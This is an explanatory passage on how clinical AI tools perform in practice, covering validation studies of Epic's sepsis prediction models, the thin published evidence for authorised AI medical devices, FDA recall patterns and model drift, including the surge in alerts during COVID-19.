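Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, all of which had retrained it. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. This time the figures Epic had reported, 0.83 to 0.86, were about right.

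Most alerts were still false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so one hospital cannot safely copy another's setting. The 60% excludes patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against relying on scores that early. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity there to about 42%, although for them an alert could have given staff less than an hour's warning.

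In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a retrained copy of the model silently at nine hospitals in and around Massachusetts. Over 198,494 encounters, the AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 under three standard definitions of sepsis. Two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who then went home, very few of whom had sepsis, which makes it easier to rank patients correctly. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC under the middle definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75. It was also 0.75 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. Cutting off the scores at the first blood culture or antibiotic order did not lower it.

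The number of false alerts also depends on how evaluators count them. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version without local training on 31,951 hospitalisations. When they judged the model by each patient's highest score, the AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When they judged each hourly prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly method is closer to what a nurse experiences. Muting the model for eight hours after each alert lowered the AUROC to 0.53, probably because early false alerts silenced later, correct ones.

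By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the first. It is unclear whether either version saves lives. Dutta and colleagues cite only one study that suggests a benefit, in which the odds of death from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced alerts from the first version. But staff who look harder for sepsis also find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if treatment does not improve.

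### The evidence behind authorised devices

Few products have had as much outside testing as Epic's model. Ong, Taribagil and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, looked for published evidence on 36 authorised products that analyse images of the eye. Seven of them (19%) had no peer-reviewed evidence of their performance, and another eight had only one study. The remaining products brought the total to 131 studies, with these features:

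| Feature | Share of the 131 studies |
|---|---|
| Independent of the manufacturer | 38% |
| Stated which version of the model they tested | 27% |
| Compared the product with human readers | 22% |
| Let the product affect patients' care | 8% |
| Randomised trial | 1 study |

If a study doesn't state which version of a product it tested, a buyer cannot tell whether the results apply to the version now on sale. Subgroup performance is also hard to judge, because these studies gave data on age or sex for only about half of their patient groups, and on ethnicity for 21%. The evidence varied widely between products. LumineticsCore, which detects eye disease caused by diabetes, had a randomised trial and tests in several countries, while OphtAI, which detects the same disease and two others, had only retrospective studies and no external validation.

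A product with no published studies may still have passed good tests, because manufacturers submit evidence to regulators privately. But the FDA was the only regulator in the review that published summaries of the main trials, and only three of the 36 products had FDA authorisation. Doctors therefore cannot examine the evidence that regulators relied on to accept most of these products.

Evidence that patients benefit is rarer still. Only three of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by December 2025 have been tested on patient outcomes, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

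### Recalls

A company that finds a fault in a device after release may recall it, which often means correcting the product rather than withdrawing it. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. MedTech Dive reports that 60 of the devices (6%) accounted for 182 recall events. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, followed by functions that were delayed or stopped working. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

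There were fewer than 182 separate faults, because the researchers counted each pairing of a recall with a device, and one fault can affect several devices. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers. But *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found a similar pattern, with 43 of 903 devices (5%) recalled after a median of 1.2 years. Both studies may make recalls look earlier than they are, since a device authorised in 2023 could not yet have had a recall in its fifth year.

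Recalls undercount errors because someone has to notice that the software was wrong, suspect a fault and report it. A radiologist who overrules a false alarm will rarely do all three. A pneumonia model that misses 10% of cases, the rate stated in its instructions, has no defect to recall, even if a hospital would consider that rate too high. Recall counts also leave out software that never went through FDA review, such as Epic's first sepsis model.

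In the 2025 recall study, devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren and Caiani, 2026) reports a similar link for devices whose public records lacked information on clinical studies. These findings are a reason for caution about such devices, but they do not prove that more validation would have prevented the recalls. TechTarget reports that most recalls involved publicly traded companies. These companies may sell to more hospitals, so more people could notice a fault, and they may also tend to use the 510(k) route, which does not require a clinical trial. If both are true, the link between missing validation and recalls could arise without one causing the other. A device may also have been tested even if its public summary lacks that information, and a study of diagnostic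 accuracy might not reveal that the software sometimes freezes.

Tinglong Dai, the 2025 study's lead author, told MedTech Dive that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not undergone clinical trials. This means little by itself, because most devices without recalls have not undergone trials either.

### Changes in performance over time

There is little evidence on how often models get worse after release. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) screened 628 articles for *Clinical AI Beyond Development* and found only 18 that met their criteria, few of which followed a model in live use. The studies differed too much to be combined into an overall rate of decline.

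Studies of medical systems after release had mixed results. Schinkel and colleagues (2023) found stable performance even though the clinical setting changed. Chi and colleagues (2022) found that calibration could worsen while the model still ranked patients about as well as before, so a hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have missed the problem. Rohren and colleagues (2025) linked changes in false alarms to the scanner's manufacturer and to flaws in the images.

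A successful model can also appear to get worse. Suppose a model correctly predicts that each of 100 patients has a 40% risk of deteriorating, staff act on its warnings, and only 20 patients deteriorate. The model seems to have predicted twice the true risk. If the developers retrain it on these records, it may predict a 20% risk for similar patients. Staff might then stop intervening, and 40 in 100 would deteriorate again. El Arab and colleagues describe a study in which monitoring that accounted for this effect could prevent harmful retraining.

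COVID-19 changed hospitals much more abruptly. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts from Epic's first model in the three weeks before and the three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. Michigan's hospital paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. The study did not measure accuracy, so the model may have been responding correctly to sicker patients, but the extra alerts still burdened a busy staff.

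Developers seldom prepare for such changes. Siguachi and Williams (2026) reviewed 390 studies of clinical models from 2020 and 2021, and only 9% mentioned any plan or method for updating the model.

### Which failures could earlier tests have caught?

Epic's first sepsis model was already inaccurate at Michigan soon after its release, before the pandemic, so a local test could have found the problem before the alerts went live. About 1,500 hospitalisations, less than two weeks' worth at Michigan, would have been enough. They would have included about 100 cases of sepsis, giving an AUROC of 0.63 a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.57 to 0.69, well below the lowest figure Epic reported. The test would have had to use clinical criteria for sepsis and exclude scores calculated after doctors had acted. A silent trial could also have counted the alerts.

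No test in 2019 could have included patients with COVID-19. A stress test might have shown that a sicker mix of patients would trigger more alerts, but it could not have predicted when those alerts would come or whether they would be right. A silent trial would also miss any changes caused by staff acting on a model's warnings. At Michigan, it helped that nurses reported the problem and someone had the authority to turn the alerts off.

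For other failures, it is harder to tell whether a test before release could have caught them. If a model raises false alarms on images from one make of scanner, a test could have caught this at a hospital that already owned the scanner, but not at one that bought it two years later. An early recall suggests that the fault was present at release, but a software update soon afterwards could also have introduced it. To tell these cases apart, investigators need to know which software version and equipment were in use when the errors began.
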